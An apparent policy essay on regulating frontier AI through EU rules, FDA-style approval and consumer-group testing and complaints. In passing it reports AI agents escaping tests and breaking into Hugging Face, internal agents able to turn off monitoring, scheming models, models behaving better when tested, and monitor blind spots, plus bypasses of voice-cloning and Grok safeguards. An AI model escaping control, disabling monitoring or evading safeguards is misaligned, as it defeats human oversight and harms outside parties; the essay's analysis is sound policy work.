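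Some requests covered security, independent testing, and how developers monitor models after release. Mondaq reports that others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their stricter duties.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

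She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This seriously weakens any system that relies on developers to report incidents, because a company cannot report an escape it has not noticed. California alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face.

Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations next. As of early December, it does not appear to have fined a developer under these rules, or restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

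The AI Office has meanwhile been adding sources of information. It has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler. It has also asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" (European Commission's *Call for participants*), which presumably means letting evaluators work inside the companies. Such evaluations could help the office discover incidents the companies have missed.

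Virkkunen said that warnings from some people in the industry that AI might one day wipe out humanity could be marketing. She also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). That standard would leave the decision to the developer and favour companies that say less about the dangers.

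### Approval before release

Some people want a regulator to decide which frontier models reach the market. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* calls for an AI equivalent of the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and says companies have already broken their voluntary commitments.

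The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the comparison in detail. AI Now, a research institute often critical of the technology industry, brought together doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and former officials to discuss it.

The FDA got its main powers after disasters. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children, Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also made them show that their drugs worked.

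A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug must run trials. It agrees with the FDA on an end point, the result that will count as success, such as longer survival. If that result would take too long to measure, the company may use a surrogate end point, such as smaller tumours. The FDA then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks and can refuse to approve it.

AI Now considers premarket approval the most powerful stage of drug regulation because a company can't earn anything from a drug until the FDA approves it. The FDA's power falls sharply once the drug is on sale. Approval also makes companies produce knowledge that they might not otherwise pay for. AI Now contrasts this with red-teaming, in which AI companies choose how to attack their own models and generally look only for failures, without checking whether the models deliver the promised benefits.

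But AI Now doesn't recommend simply copying the FDA. It thinks the FDA's approach works best for particular applications, such as software that reads X-rays, because a regulator can test whether they are safe and effective. Nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide. It also suggests that developers should at least document their models and training data.

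The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applies the FDA's methods directly to frontier models. In it, Connor Dunlop and Merlin Stein praise the FDA for managing risks from before a product is designed until after it is sold. Both institutes could be right if approval meant only that a model had passed checks for a few specified dangers, not that it was safe for everything. The regulator running those checks could leave X-ray software to the medical regulator.

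#### Testing for one danger

To test whether a model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, a regulator could give 100 volunteers the model and an internet connection, and another 100 only the connection. Each volunteer would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. If 20 succeeded with the model and 5 without it, the regulator would have good evidence that the model helps. Success at the harmless tasks would be a surrogate end point, as tumour shrinkage is in cancer drug trials.

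Regulators and developers would still have to agree on the tasks and on how much help is too much. This kind of test would be much less useful for checking whether a model might escape its developer's control, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

Drug trials miss rare side effects too. If a side effect harms one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that it will harm no one in a trial of 3,000 patients. The FDA therefore monitors drugs after approval. This is possible because the early victims are usually few, whereas the first failure of a frontier model could be much worse.

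#### What aircraft have that models lack

Aviation regulators generally expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a new aircraft for long enough to prove this, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

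Developers can try something similar by having one model monitor another. Suppose the first misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and the second misses 1% of bad behaviour. If their errors were independent, bad behaviour would go undetected once in a million tasks. But two models with similar training may have the same blind spots. If the monitor misses half of the first model's bad behaviour, it goes undetected once in 20,000 tasks, 50 times as often.

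| | Medicine | Airliner | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | A particular illness, though doctors may prescribe it for others | Flying within limits on weight, speed and weather | Almost anything a customer asks for |
| Agreed tests | Trials with end points the FDA has accepted | Detailed requirements for parts, plus test flights | Some tests for hacking and biology, but no generally accepted pass mark |
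| Measurable failure rate | Yes for common side effects, poorly for rare ones | Yes for many parts | Yes on a fixed set of tasks, no for its behaviour in general |
| Changes after approval | Important changes need approval | Important changes need approval | Developers update models often |

Approval can also fail when the regulator depends on the company. US officials let Boeing do much of the certification work on its 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate in the same way because developers employ most of the experts.

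A regulator that evaluated models itself would be expensive. AI Now puts the FDA's budget at $7.2 billion in 2024, nearly 50 times the CPSC's. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, which gives the companies some leverage. AI Now also says the FDA's hurdles hold back competition, and it quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing AI a recipe for "technological stagnation". Delay can also make people less safe. For example, hospitals would have to wait for a model that could find dangerous flaws in their software.

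### Is product safety the wrong foundation?

Defenders of the EU's approach can say that it uses existing institutions. European countries have inspectors, testing laboratories and a shared system of standards, and companies know how to work with them. The rules apply before anyone is hurt and cover foreign companies that sell in the EU. Virkkunen says the AI Act can keep up with the technology because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab 48).

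Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos objected in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that the draft law expected providers to foresee how people would use their systems. They proposed a separate category for general-purpose systems, with continuing checks for systemic risk. The final Act is fairly close to this for the most capable models. Its systemic-risk rules do not depend on a model's intended purpose or require a conformity assessment. But the duties generally depend on a developer putting a model on the market, which leaves a gap for models that companies use only internally.

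The objection about fundamental rights is harder to answer. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that private standards bodies with little experience of rights would make many of the real decisions. Engineers can specify how much weight a ladder must hold, but they have no special authority to decide how many more women than men a recruitment program may reject, which is a political and legal question.

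The EU law scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that combining product safety with fundamental rights may serve neither well. Product safety rules allow some failures if they are rare enough. A toaster that starts one fire in 10 million uses may be acceptable, but a woman rejected by a hiring program because of her sex has been wronged even if the program treats 99.9% of applicants fairly. She needs a way to challenge the decision, which a safety certificate does not give her.

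This is a good reason not to rely on product-safety law against discrimination or surveillance. It is a weaker reason not to use that law against pathogens and cyberattacks, where the main questions are how likely and how severe the harm would be, and which safeguards work. The main obstacle there is technical, because regulators still lack reliable ways to measure those risks before a model is released.

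## What can consumer organisations test, demand and enforce?

A regulator that cannot reliably measure a model's dangers needs others to bring it evidence. Consumer organisations have done this for decades with cots, cars and household appliances, and some now do it with AI. The effect of their complaints and lawsuits depends heavily on the country, because only some laws oblige an authority or a court to respond.

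### Who has to answer a complaint?

In the United States, anyone can complain to the FTC, but the FTC does not have to act. In 2023, CAIDP waited more than three months without an acknowledgement of its complaint. A few places let an organisation go to court instead. The District of Columbia lets a non-profit sue over a consumer product that it bought to test. A group that subscribed to ChatGPT and found OpenAI's claims about it to be false might have a case there without finding an unhappy customer. But the District's law covers trade practices, so the group would be challenging the claims, not the model's general safety.

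In the United Kingdom, the *Enterprise Act 2002* lets a few consumer bodies, designated by ministers, send the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that appears to be significantly harming consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days and give its reasons. According to the CMA, it can take enforcement action, study the market, recommend a new law or do nothing.

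Few organisations have this right. Money and Mental Health, a charity, was the seventh to receive it, says its chief executive, Helen Undy. Under the government's guidance, *Super-complaints*, applicants should show that they are independent, have a record of representing consumers and can handle questions of competition and economics. They don't have to show any technical expertise. Ministers can withdraw the right from a group that files frivolous complaints.

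A second British scheme, which began in January 2026, lets expert organisations complain to Ofcom, the communications regulator, about online services that risk significant harm to users or the public (Ofcom, *Online safety super-complaints*, 2026). Ofcom takes up to 30 days to decide whether a group is eligible, and then usually responds within 90 days. The scheme could cover sexual images that a chatbot posts on a social network, but not an agent that escapes from a developer's test. Neither scheme enforces safety duties on general-purpose models, because Parliament has not enacted any.

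A 2020 EU directive on representative actions lets consumer groups take companies to court. Each country designates "qualified entities", mostly consumer organisations, which can ask a judge to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws or to make it compensate consumers. To get an order stopping the company, they don't have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. The judge can also order the company to disclose evidence, which would help a group that has no access to a developer's records.

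The AI Act extended this right with a single sentence, in the European Commission's *Article 110* (2024), that adds the Act to the directive's list of laws. The list covers the whole Act, so the duties on general-purpose models seem to be included. The Commission would still be the main enforcer, and a developer could argue that a judge in Lisbon should not rule on whether a model's risk assessment was good enough before the Commission does. The group would also have to show that the violation harmed consumers or could harm them. A developer's failure to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm would meet this condition much more easily than poor security around an unreleased model.

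Lawyers have not settled how far anyone outside government can enforce these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act gives EU citizens no private right to sue and leaves enforcement almost entirely to public authorities. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright* examines whether private parties could use German law to enforce the copyright duties. No court appears to have ruled in a representative action over a general-purpose model's duties.

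A consumer group has less power when it complains to the Commission. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Other people can complain to national authorities, but these mainly supervise finished systems. A consumer group could perhaps qualify for the Commission's channel by publishing its own simple GPT-based chatbot to answer questions about refunds. No group appears to have tried this.

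Some groups can also send an "external alert" to the EU's network of consumer authorities, as *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes. An alert reaches several authorities at once, but they don't have to open a case. The AI Act isn't on the list of laws this network enforces, so an alert about a chatbot would have to rely on other rules, such as those against misleading advertising.

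| Right | Who can use it | What must follow | Does it reach duties on general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the FTC | Anyone | Nothing | No, only deceptive or unfair practices |
| Super-complaint to the CMA | Designated consumer bodies | A published response with reasons within 90 days | No, the UK has no such duties |
| Super-complaint to Ofcom | Eligible expert organisations | A response, usually within 90 days | No, only regulated online services |
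| EU representative action | Qualified entities | A court decision | Apparently, but no court has confirmed it |
| EU external alert | Designated bodies | Nothing | No, only the consumer laws on the network's list |
| Complaint to the Commission about a model | Companies building on the model | The Commission considers it | Yes |

These rights still improve on the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius complained in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the draft gave consumer groups no rights, and predicted that enforcement would be weak without pressure from the public.

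### What have their tests and complaints achieved?

The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023) was one of the first long studies of generative AI by a consumer organisation. The government-funded Council reviewed European law, existing research and reported problems, but did not test models itself. The report's chapter on harms covers problems such as the power of big technology companies and the difficulty of seeing how AI systems work.

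The Council used the study to start a campaign. On the day the study was published, groups from 14 European countries asked their national authorities to investigate generative AI risks, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). They wanted authorities to act before the AI Act took effect, and TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*, from a network of European and American consumer groups, repeats this demand. The final Act included duties for general-purpose models, but many other organisations also lobbied for them, so it's hard to say how much the study contributed.

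#### Voice cloning

In 2025, Consumer Reports tested whether six companies' products would let someone clone a person's voice without permission. Criminals use cloned voices to impersonate relatives in trouble and ask for money. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with each product.

Four of the six companies asked the testers only to tick a box or make a similar promise that they had the right to use the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A fifth, Resemble AI, required a live recording. The testers got around this by playing the audio from a computer, NBC Miami reports. The sixth, Descript, asked for a recorded statement of consent, which Consumer Reports thought people could also bypass.

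Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* calls for a technical check on consent and suggests that products with minimal safeguards may violate consumer law. No company appears to have announced a change in response. The test was still good because anyone with an account could repeat it and the results were easy to compare.

#### Talking toys

A test of AI toys had a quicker effect. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy in Singapore. The report is part of an annual series on dangerous toys that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published for 40 years. Companies market AI toys for children aged 3 to 12, but most of the toys use the same technology as adult chatbots.

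Some of the toys told the testers where a child could find matches or knives. One discussed adult sexual topics at length and brought up new ones itself. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. Another was always listening and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

FoloToy's toy bear Kumma had explained how to find and light matches. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit. The bear was back on sale the next month. PIRG tested it again and found that it no longer gave its earlier answers about matches or sexual kinks, according to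 *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

This is the clearest case of a consumer group getting an AI product changed without needing a regulator. OpenAI could cut off the toymaker under its own rules, and it had good reason to because it had just announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers. The same method would be much less effective against OpenAI itself, since no supplier could cut off its access to GPT. PIRG called the result a small victory because AI toys in general were still "practically unregulated".

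#### Grok

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA), an association of consumer groups, warned about xAI's Grok months before Grok's worst known failure. After xAI released an image and video tool in August 2025 with a "spicy" mode that could produce nudity, CFA and 14 other groups asked the FTC, state attorneys general and federal prosecutors to investigate.

The Consumer Federation of America and other groups tested xAI's tool on 11 August for their *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). The tool would not apply its "spicy" mode to uploaded photos, but it would make nude videos from images it had generated, which could look like real people. The age check on mobile phones preselected the birth year 2000, so a child could pass it by accepting the default. The groups argued that xAI might be breaking state laws against non-consensual intimate images, laws against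 unfair and deceptive practices, and a federal law on children's privacy.

The groups also warned that xAI could remove the limit on real photos at any time. Around the end of December, users of X began getting the Grok account to "undress" people, including children, in photos posted there. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) followed on 5 January. It blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company and rejected the idea that the AI had gone rogue. Ferguson makes a similar point when he compares AI to a tool. The comparison fits this case better than the attack on Hugging Face because xAI had chosen to offer the feature.

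A right like the British super-complaint might have helped. An American authority with 90 days to respond to the August request would have had to publish its decision by 12 November, more than a month before the images spread. It might have decided to do nothing, but it would have had to explain why.

On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people in images. By then California had opened an investigation, and several countries had blocked the chatbot or started inquiries, according to Channels Television's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). CFA's letter added to the pressure, but X probably paid more attention to the governments. TechSpot reports that journalists in the UK could still make such images after the change, often by rephrasing the request. In late January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI about the problem,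 according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

Consumer groups also tried to use the government's power as a customer. The Biggish's *Nonprofits demand federal Grok ban after thousands of nonconsensual deepfakes generated* reports that Public Citizen, CFA and CAIDP asked the federal government to suspend its use of Grok. The government can refuse to buy a product without proving that anyone broke the law.

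#### Sora

In November 2025, Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2, a model that makes realistic videos. The letter to Sam Altman, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), also went to the FTC and two congressional committees. It relied on other people's tests. Researchers had got past the protections against impersonation within 24 hours of launch, and free online tools could remove the watermark in under four minutes. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, got the model to make convincing videos for 16 of 20 false claims.

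The following March, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the Sora app, but nothing suggests that the letter caused the decision. OpenAI said it wanted to focus its people and computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would continue working on simulations for robotics.

Public Citizen's letter describes complaints that worked better. OpenAI had paused some videos of dead celebrities after their estates objected, and tightened its rules on living ones after pressure from the actor Bryan Cranston and his union. These complainants had legal rights in the celebrities' images, or could at least credibly threaten to sue, while Public Citizen was asking OpenAI to act for the general public.

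### When the government let outsiders write the rules

Two American experiments in the 1970s gave consumer groups more than a right to complain. The first was in the original Consumer Product Safety Act. When the CPSC decided that a product needed a mandatory standard, it generally had to invite outsiders to draft it, and it could contribute to their costs. A trade association, a testing laboratory or a consumer group could apply. The winner normally had 150 days to develop the standard and had to let other interested people take part.

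In 1974 the CPSC chose Consumers Union, as Consumer Reports was then called, to draft the standard for power lawnmowers. The mower industry had wanted the agency to adopt the industry's own voluntary standard. Consumers Union delivered its draft in July 1975, but the CPSC's staff did a lot more work on it before the agency published a final rule in February 1979. The rule covered only walk-behind mowers. Its most important requirement was that the blade stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the handle.

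Manufacturers challenged the rule in court. In 1980 a federal appeals court upheld the blade requirement but threw out a test for the grass discharge chute, because there was too little evidence that it would prevent injuries. The blade requirement made mowers safer and still applies, but it didn't take effect until 1982, nearly eight years after Consumers Union got the job.

The process failed mostly because a rule required much more than a draft. The CPSC also needed injury data, engineering tests and a cost-benefit analysis that would hold up in court, and outsiders rarely had the time or money to produce all of that in 150 days. Having an industry group write the draft didn't solve the problem either. In 1978 a court threw out part of a pool slide standard that the swimming pool trade association had drafted. That year Congress let the CPSC write its own standards, and in 1981 it abolished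 the outside drafting process and told the agency to rely on voluntary standards where they were adequate.

The delay would be much worse for frontier models, because a rule that took eight years to write could require tests and safeguards for models nobody used any more. A consumer group might do better to take on a narrower task, such as drafting the questions a developer has to answer before a release, and leave the technical limits to a regulator that can update them.

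#### Paying groups to take part

In the second experiment, Congress allowed the FTC in 1975 to pay the costs of people who took part in its rulemakings, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. Recipients had to be unable to afford to take part and had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard. The FTC could spend up to $1 million a year on this, roughly $6 million in today's money. No more than a quarter could go to people whom the proposed rule would regulate.

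Consumer groups used the money to gather evidence and question industry witnesses in proceedings including those on funerals, used cars and advertising to children. The funeral rule, which the FTC adopted in 1982, still requires funeral homes to give customers itemised prices. The groups' evidence probably helped, although FTC staff had started the work and would have continued without the groups.

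Critics in Congress and industry complained that a few groups received much of the money and that the FTC was paying people who already agreed with its staff. The proposal to restrict advertising to children caused the most anger, and the FTC eventually dropped it. In 1980 Congress limited the agency's rulemaking powers and capped what any one group could receive. It repealed the funding power in 1994, long after the programme had become largely inactive.

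The complaint about favouritism was serious. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the state to pay for experts to help public-interest groups watch the regulator as well as the firm, but a group is less likely to criticise a regulator that decides whether to renew its funding. An independent board could award the money instead, or the law could fund a group automatically once enough people had joined it. For frontier AI, either would be more useful than another right to complain, because the groups most lack people who can judge the evidence.

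### What could they test on a frontier model?

Consumer organisations are good at testing what a company actually sells. They can buy a product anonymously, so the company cannot prepare a special version for them, and test it again after the company says it has fixed a problem. Many also hear directly from customers. If 40 people report that the same chatbot talked them out of seeing a doctor, a consumer organisation may notice the pattern before a regulator does.

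Consumer organisations' testing methods work well for failures that are fairly common. Suppose a toy gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 200. A tester has about a 22% chance of seeing this in 50 conversations and a 92% chance in 500, which a small team could complete in a few weeks. If the failure happened once in a million conversations, the team would almost certainly miss it, while a developer with hundreds of millions of users would see it every day.

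Dangerous capabilities are harder to test because the necessary skills are rare. To find out whether a model helps beginners with the laboratory skills behind a biological weapon, a group would need biologists, security specialists and a safe laboratory. Paying 200 volunteers $2,000 each would add $400,000 to the cost. The group would also have to test the model with its safeguards on, unless the developer agreed to provide a version without them. Developers often test that version themselves, which shows what an attacker might get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model.

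Even testers who use an ordinary account could lose access, because developers' terms generally forbid attempts to get help with weapons or hacking. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models in good faith.

Consumer organisations would also be unable to publish some findings in full. Consumer Reports can change what people buy by explaining exactly what is wrong with a car. If it got a chatbot to give working instructions for a nerve agent, it could not print them, and readers would have to trust its summary. They may well do so, because it has a long record of independent testing, but the developer could dispute a result that nobody else was allowed to see.

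A partnership with a specialist evaluator such as METR would fill some of these gaps. The evaluator would bring technical staff, and the consumer group would bring lawyers, publicity and members who can hold the group to account. METR usually needs a developer's cooperation to study unreleased models, so campaigning against that developer would be awkward. A consumer group doesn't depend on developers such as OpenAI, so it could publish criticism or file a complaint more freely. But the developer would probably refuse to let the evaluator share confidential results with a group that might sue.

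Consumer groups have begun to work with organisations that follow frontier AI closely. Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, and The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework, signed CFA's first request about Grok.

### Where do they stand on catastrophic risk?

Most consumer organisations have said more about fraud, privacy and children than about catastrophic risk. Consumer Reports' recommendations on voice cloning concern consent and enforcement of existing law. *CFA Renews Urgent Call for Enforcement Against xAI*, which repeats the Consumer Federation of America's request about Grok, quotes the federation's director of AI, Ben Winters, as saying that "AI is no different than any other product". His statement is a good answer to a company that wants special treatment, but it doesn't address whether the most capable models need stricter rules than other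 products.

European groups have asked for new laws as well as enforcement of existing ones. When the Norwegian study came out, BEUC's Ursula Pachl urged the EU to make the AI Act "as watertight as possible" and to resist lobbying by large technology companies, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*. She was talking about protecting consumers from harmful uses, which is narrower than the systemic risks the final Act covers.

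Public Citizen has gone further than other consumer organisations. In its letter about Sora, it asked OpenAI to adopt a process that "provides guarantees against the profound social risks" before any public release. A year later it joined the lawsuit asking a California judge to freeze development of the most advanced models at five companies. The lawsuit covers not only products on sale, as the letter did, but also what the companies build before they sell it.

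Groups focused on AI safety or economic policy, rather than traditional consumer organisations, sponsored and led the campaigns for California's two main frontier AI bills: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Encode sponsored both. Consumer groups may have supported the bills, but the sponsors had more influence over the text.

Consumer organisations could also comment on drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. The Commission invited nearly 1,000 participants to do so in 2024 and 2025, and civil-society groups could take part alongside companies and academics. None of the independent experts who chaired the working groups came from a consumer organisation, and model developers had separate meetings with the chairs. The final Code requires developers of the most capable models to seek outside evaluations in many cases, but it gives consumer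 organisations no formal role in choosing the evaluators or checking their work.

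## Which frontier risks does a consumer framing miss?

Most harms that consumer organisations have fought involve a buyer, a seller and a product that anyone can test. Many of the dangers that most worry AI researchers lack at least one of these. Consumer law is easiest to use when somebody has bought something, the seller has made a false claim, a court can identify the victim, someone can afford to pay compensation, and an authority has time to act before the harm occurs.

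The table checks six cases against those conditions. One is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model.

| Case | Is there a sale? | Is there a false claim? | Is there an identifiable victim? | Can someone pay? | Is there time to act before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot persuades its user to stop taking medicine | Yes | Perhaps, about safety | Yes, the user | Usually | Yes for later users, once complaints arrive |
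| A developer's agent breaks into an outside company during a test | No | Only if the developer overstated its controls | Yes, the company and perhaps its users | Yes, unless the damage is huge | Very little once the attack starts |
| A customer uses a model to make a weapon | Yes, to the attacker | Perhaps, about safeguards | Not until the attack | Not for a large attack | Yes, if tests before release reveal the danger |
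| Thieves copy a model's weights | No | Perhaps, about security | Only the developer at first | Not for a large attack | Yes before the theft, hardly any afterwards |
| A company uses a dangerous model only internally | No | Not if the company says nothing | Not until something goes wrong | Depends on the damage | Yes, if outsiders know about the model |
| Several firms race, each taking reasonable care | Yes, many | Not necessarily | No | No single firm is clearly liable | Yes, if one authority can bind them all |

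The medicine case fits the consumer framing best, and it resembles many of the lawsuits that families and states have filed. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, though an identifiable company did have to deal with the damage. Consumer law is much less useful in the other four cases.

### Models that no customer uses

Developers often use a new model inside the company before they sell it, and they may never sell some models. The internal version can be more dangerous than the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model change the company's code or start training runs, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do.

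Companies have good commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that can do AI researchers' work would help the leading company pull further ahead. Selling access to it would help competitors catch up.

One worry is that a company unknowingly gives its research work to a model that is "scheming", meaning it secretly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The model would gain access to more computers and code as the company relied on it more. Another is that rapid progress inside one company gives it enough power to threaten democratic government before outsiders realise what has happened.

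Nobody has shown that either outcome is likely. OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could turn off monitoring gives the scheming scenario some support, but an agent could do that without a long-term plan. The disclosure does show that a company can have a serious problem with a model no customer has seen.

A model used only inside a company gets none of the reviews, complaints, news stories and outside tests that a model on sale attracts. Consumer Reports cannot buy it anonymously. The company doesn't advertise it, so the FTC has no advertising claims to compare with test results. The states were partly trying to reach this kind of internal work with their demand about self-improving models, but they had to make that demand in lawsuits about a product on sale.

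Kwon and Casper trace the problem to assumptions that AI laws have inherited from product regulation. Lawmakers have tended to assume that development ends before use begins, that the danger comes from use by outsiders, and that legal duties should start when a product reaches the market. They looked at how four sets of rules handle internal models:

- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to send regulators quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The regulators do not automatically get the underlying test results. Both laws also call for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.
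- The EU AI Act probably covers many internal models, because it applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But developers owe the most detailed reports only when they place a model on the market.
- A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code and weights. Officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on unsafe deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody.

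Internal models also change constantly, which makes it hard to say when a company should test or report one again. If each daily update makes a model 1% better at finding flaws in software, no single update looks important, but after 60 updates the model is about 80% better.

Some laws apply even when nothing is sold. An American laboratory that keeps anthrax, for example, has to register and control who can enter. Stix and colleagues studied the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, and recommend that AI companies similarly limit who can use their most advanced models. They also want companies to tell selected government agencies what those models can do.

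Even a law that covers internal work can miss harm that the work causes. The EU AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, finds that only the property category could plausibly cover the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI accident of the year. But "property" here appears to mean physical objects, so the break-in might not count as a serious incident.

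### Strangers as victims, and harm that nobody can undo

A customer who uses a model to make a weapon has no complaint against the model's developer, because the product did what the customer wanted. The victims are strangers, and nobody knows who they will be until the attack. To prevent the attack, a regulator has to act on evidence about the model's abilities, because there is no injury to investigate yet.

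The evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon is worrying but incomplete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. In another study, people given a model without safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet on harmless tasks resembling steps towards a biological weapon. But earlier studies had found little or no effect, and an attacker would still need equipment, materials and practical skill.

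Consumer protection regulators learn about hazards mainly from complaints and injuries, which works badly when the harm is rare and enormous. A company with a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Its safety record would then look the same as that of a company with no risk. Punishing it after a disaster may achieve little if the damages far exceed what it can pay.

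Many such harms are also irreversible. A recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and Bengio and colleagues add that users can more easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

Irreversibility can change what a regulator should do even when the odds stay the same. Suppose a new model would bring the public $10 billion a year in benefits but has a 2% chance of letting attackers cause $1 trillion in damage. Six more months of testing would reveal whether it does. If the developer plans to publish the weights, waiting costs $5 billion in lost benefits and avoids an expected loss of $20 billion, so it is clearly worthwhile.

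A developer that keeps the model on its own servers might be able to switch it off at the first sign of trouble and prevent 95% of the damage. The expected loss would then be only $1 billion, and waiting would cost more than it saved. But if a thief copies the weights, the developer can't switch off the stolen copy. Security therefore matters as much as the decision to publish the weights, although customers have little reason to ask about it and no easy way to check it.

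The FTC has treated poor security as unfair when hackers stole customers' personal data. Model weights belong to the developer, so if they are stolen, the developer at first seems to be the only victim. The FTC would have to argue that the theft was likely to injure other people later, through an attack that nobody had yet planned.

### When every firm is careful and the total risk is still too high

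Consumer law also judges companies one at a time. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a model that causes a $100 billion disaster, and each could halve its risk by testing for three more months. With no extra testing, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4.9%. That falls to about 4.4% if one developer does the extra testing, and to about 2.5% if all five do.

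A developer that waits alone might lose $2 billion in sales to its competitors while preventing only about $500 million in expected harm. It would rather release the model immediately, even if it knew it would have to pay for any disaster it caused. If all five developers waited, none would take sales from the others, and the delay might cost each only $200 million. Together they would lose $1 billion and prevent about $2.4 billion in expected harm.

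A plaintiff would struggle to prove that any one of the five developers had behaved unreasonably. A judge might point out that the public loses nothing when a company loses sales to a competitor, but an order would still bind only the company in court. The developers might also be reluctant to agree to wait, because agreements between rivals to hold back products can draw scrutiny under competition law. Only a government can safely make them all wait, and only if they all sell or work in its jurisdiction. Bengio and colleagues note that countries face the same pressure, since each may fear that stricter rules would put it behind the others.

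The EU's duties on systemic risk come closer to a solution because they apply to every developer of the most capable models on the EU market. But each developer mainly assesses its own models and might judge a 1% risk acceptable, so somebody also has to add up the risks across developers.

Customers can also create a collective risk by relying on the same model. If 100 hospitals use 100 unrelated models, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, about one hospital a day loses its model on average and can send patients elsewhere. If they all use the same model, they all lose it at once about once in 100 days. Each hospital may have chosen the best model available, and that model may be no more defective than the others. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models already underlie services in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw could spread across all of them.

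### Does the product work?

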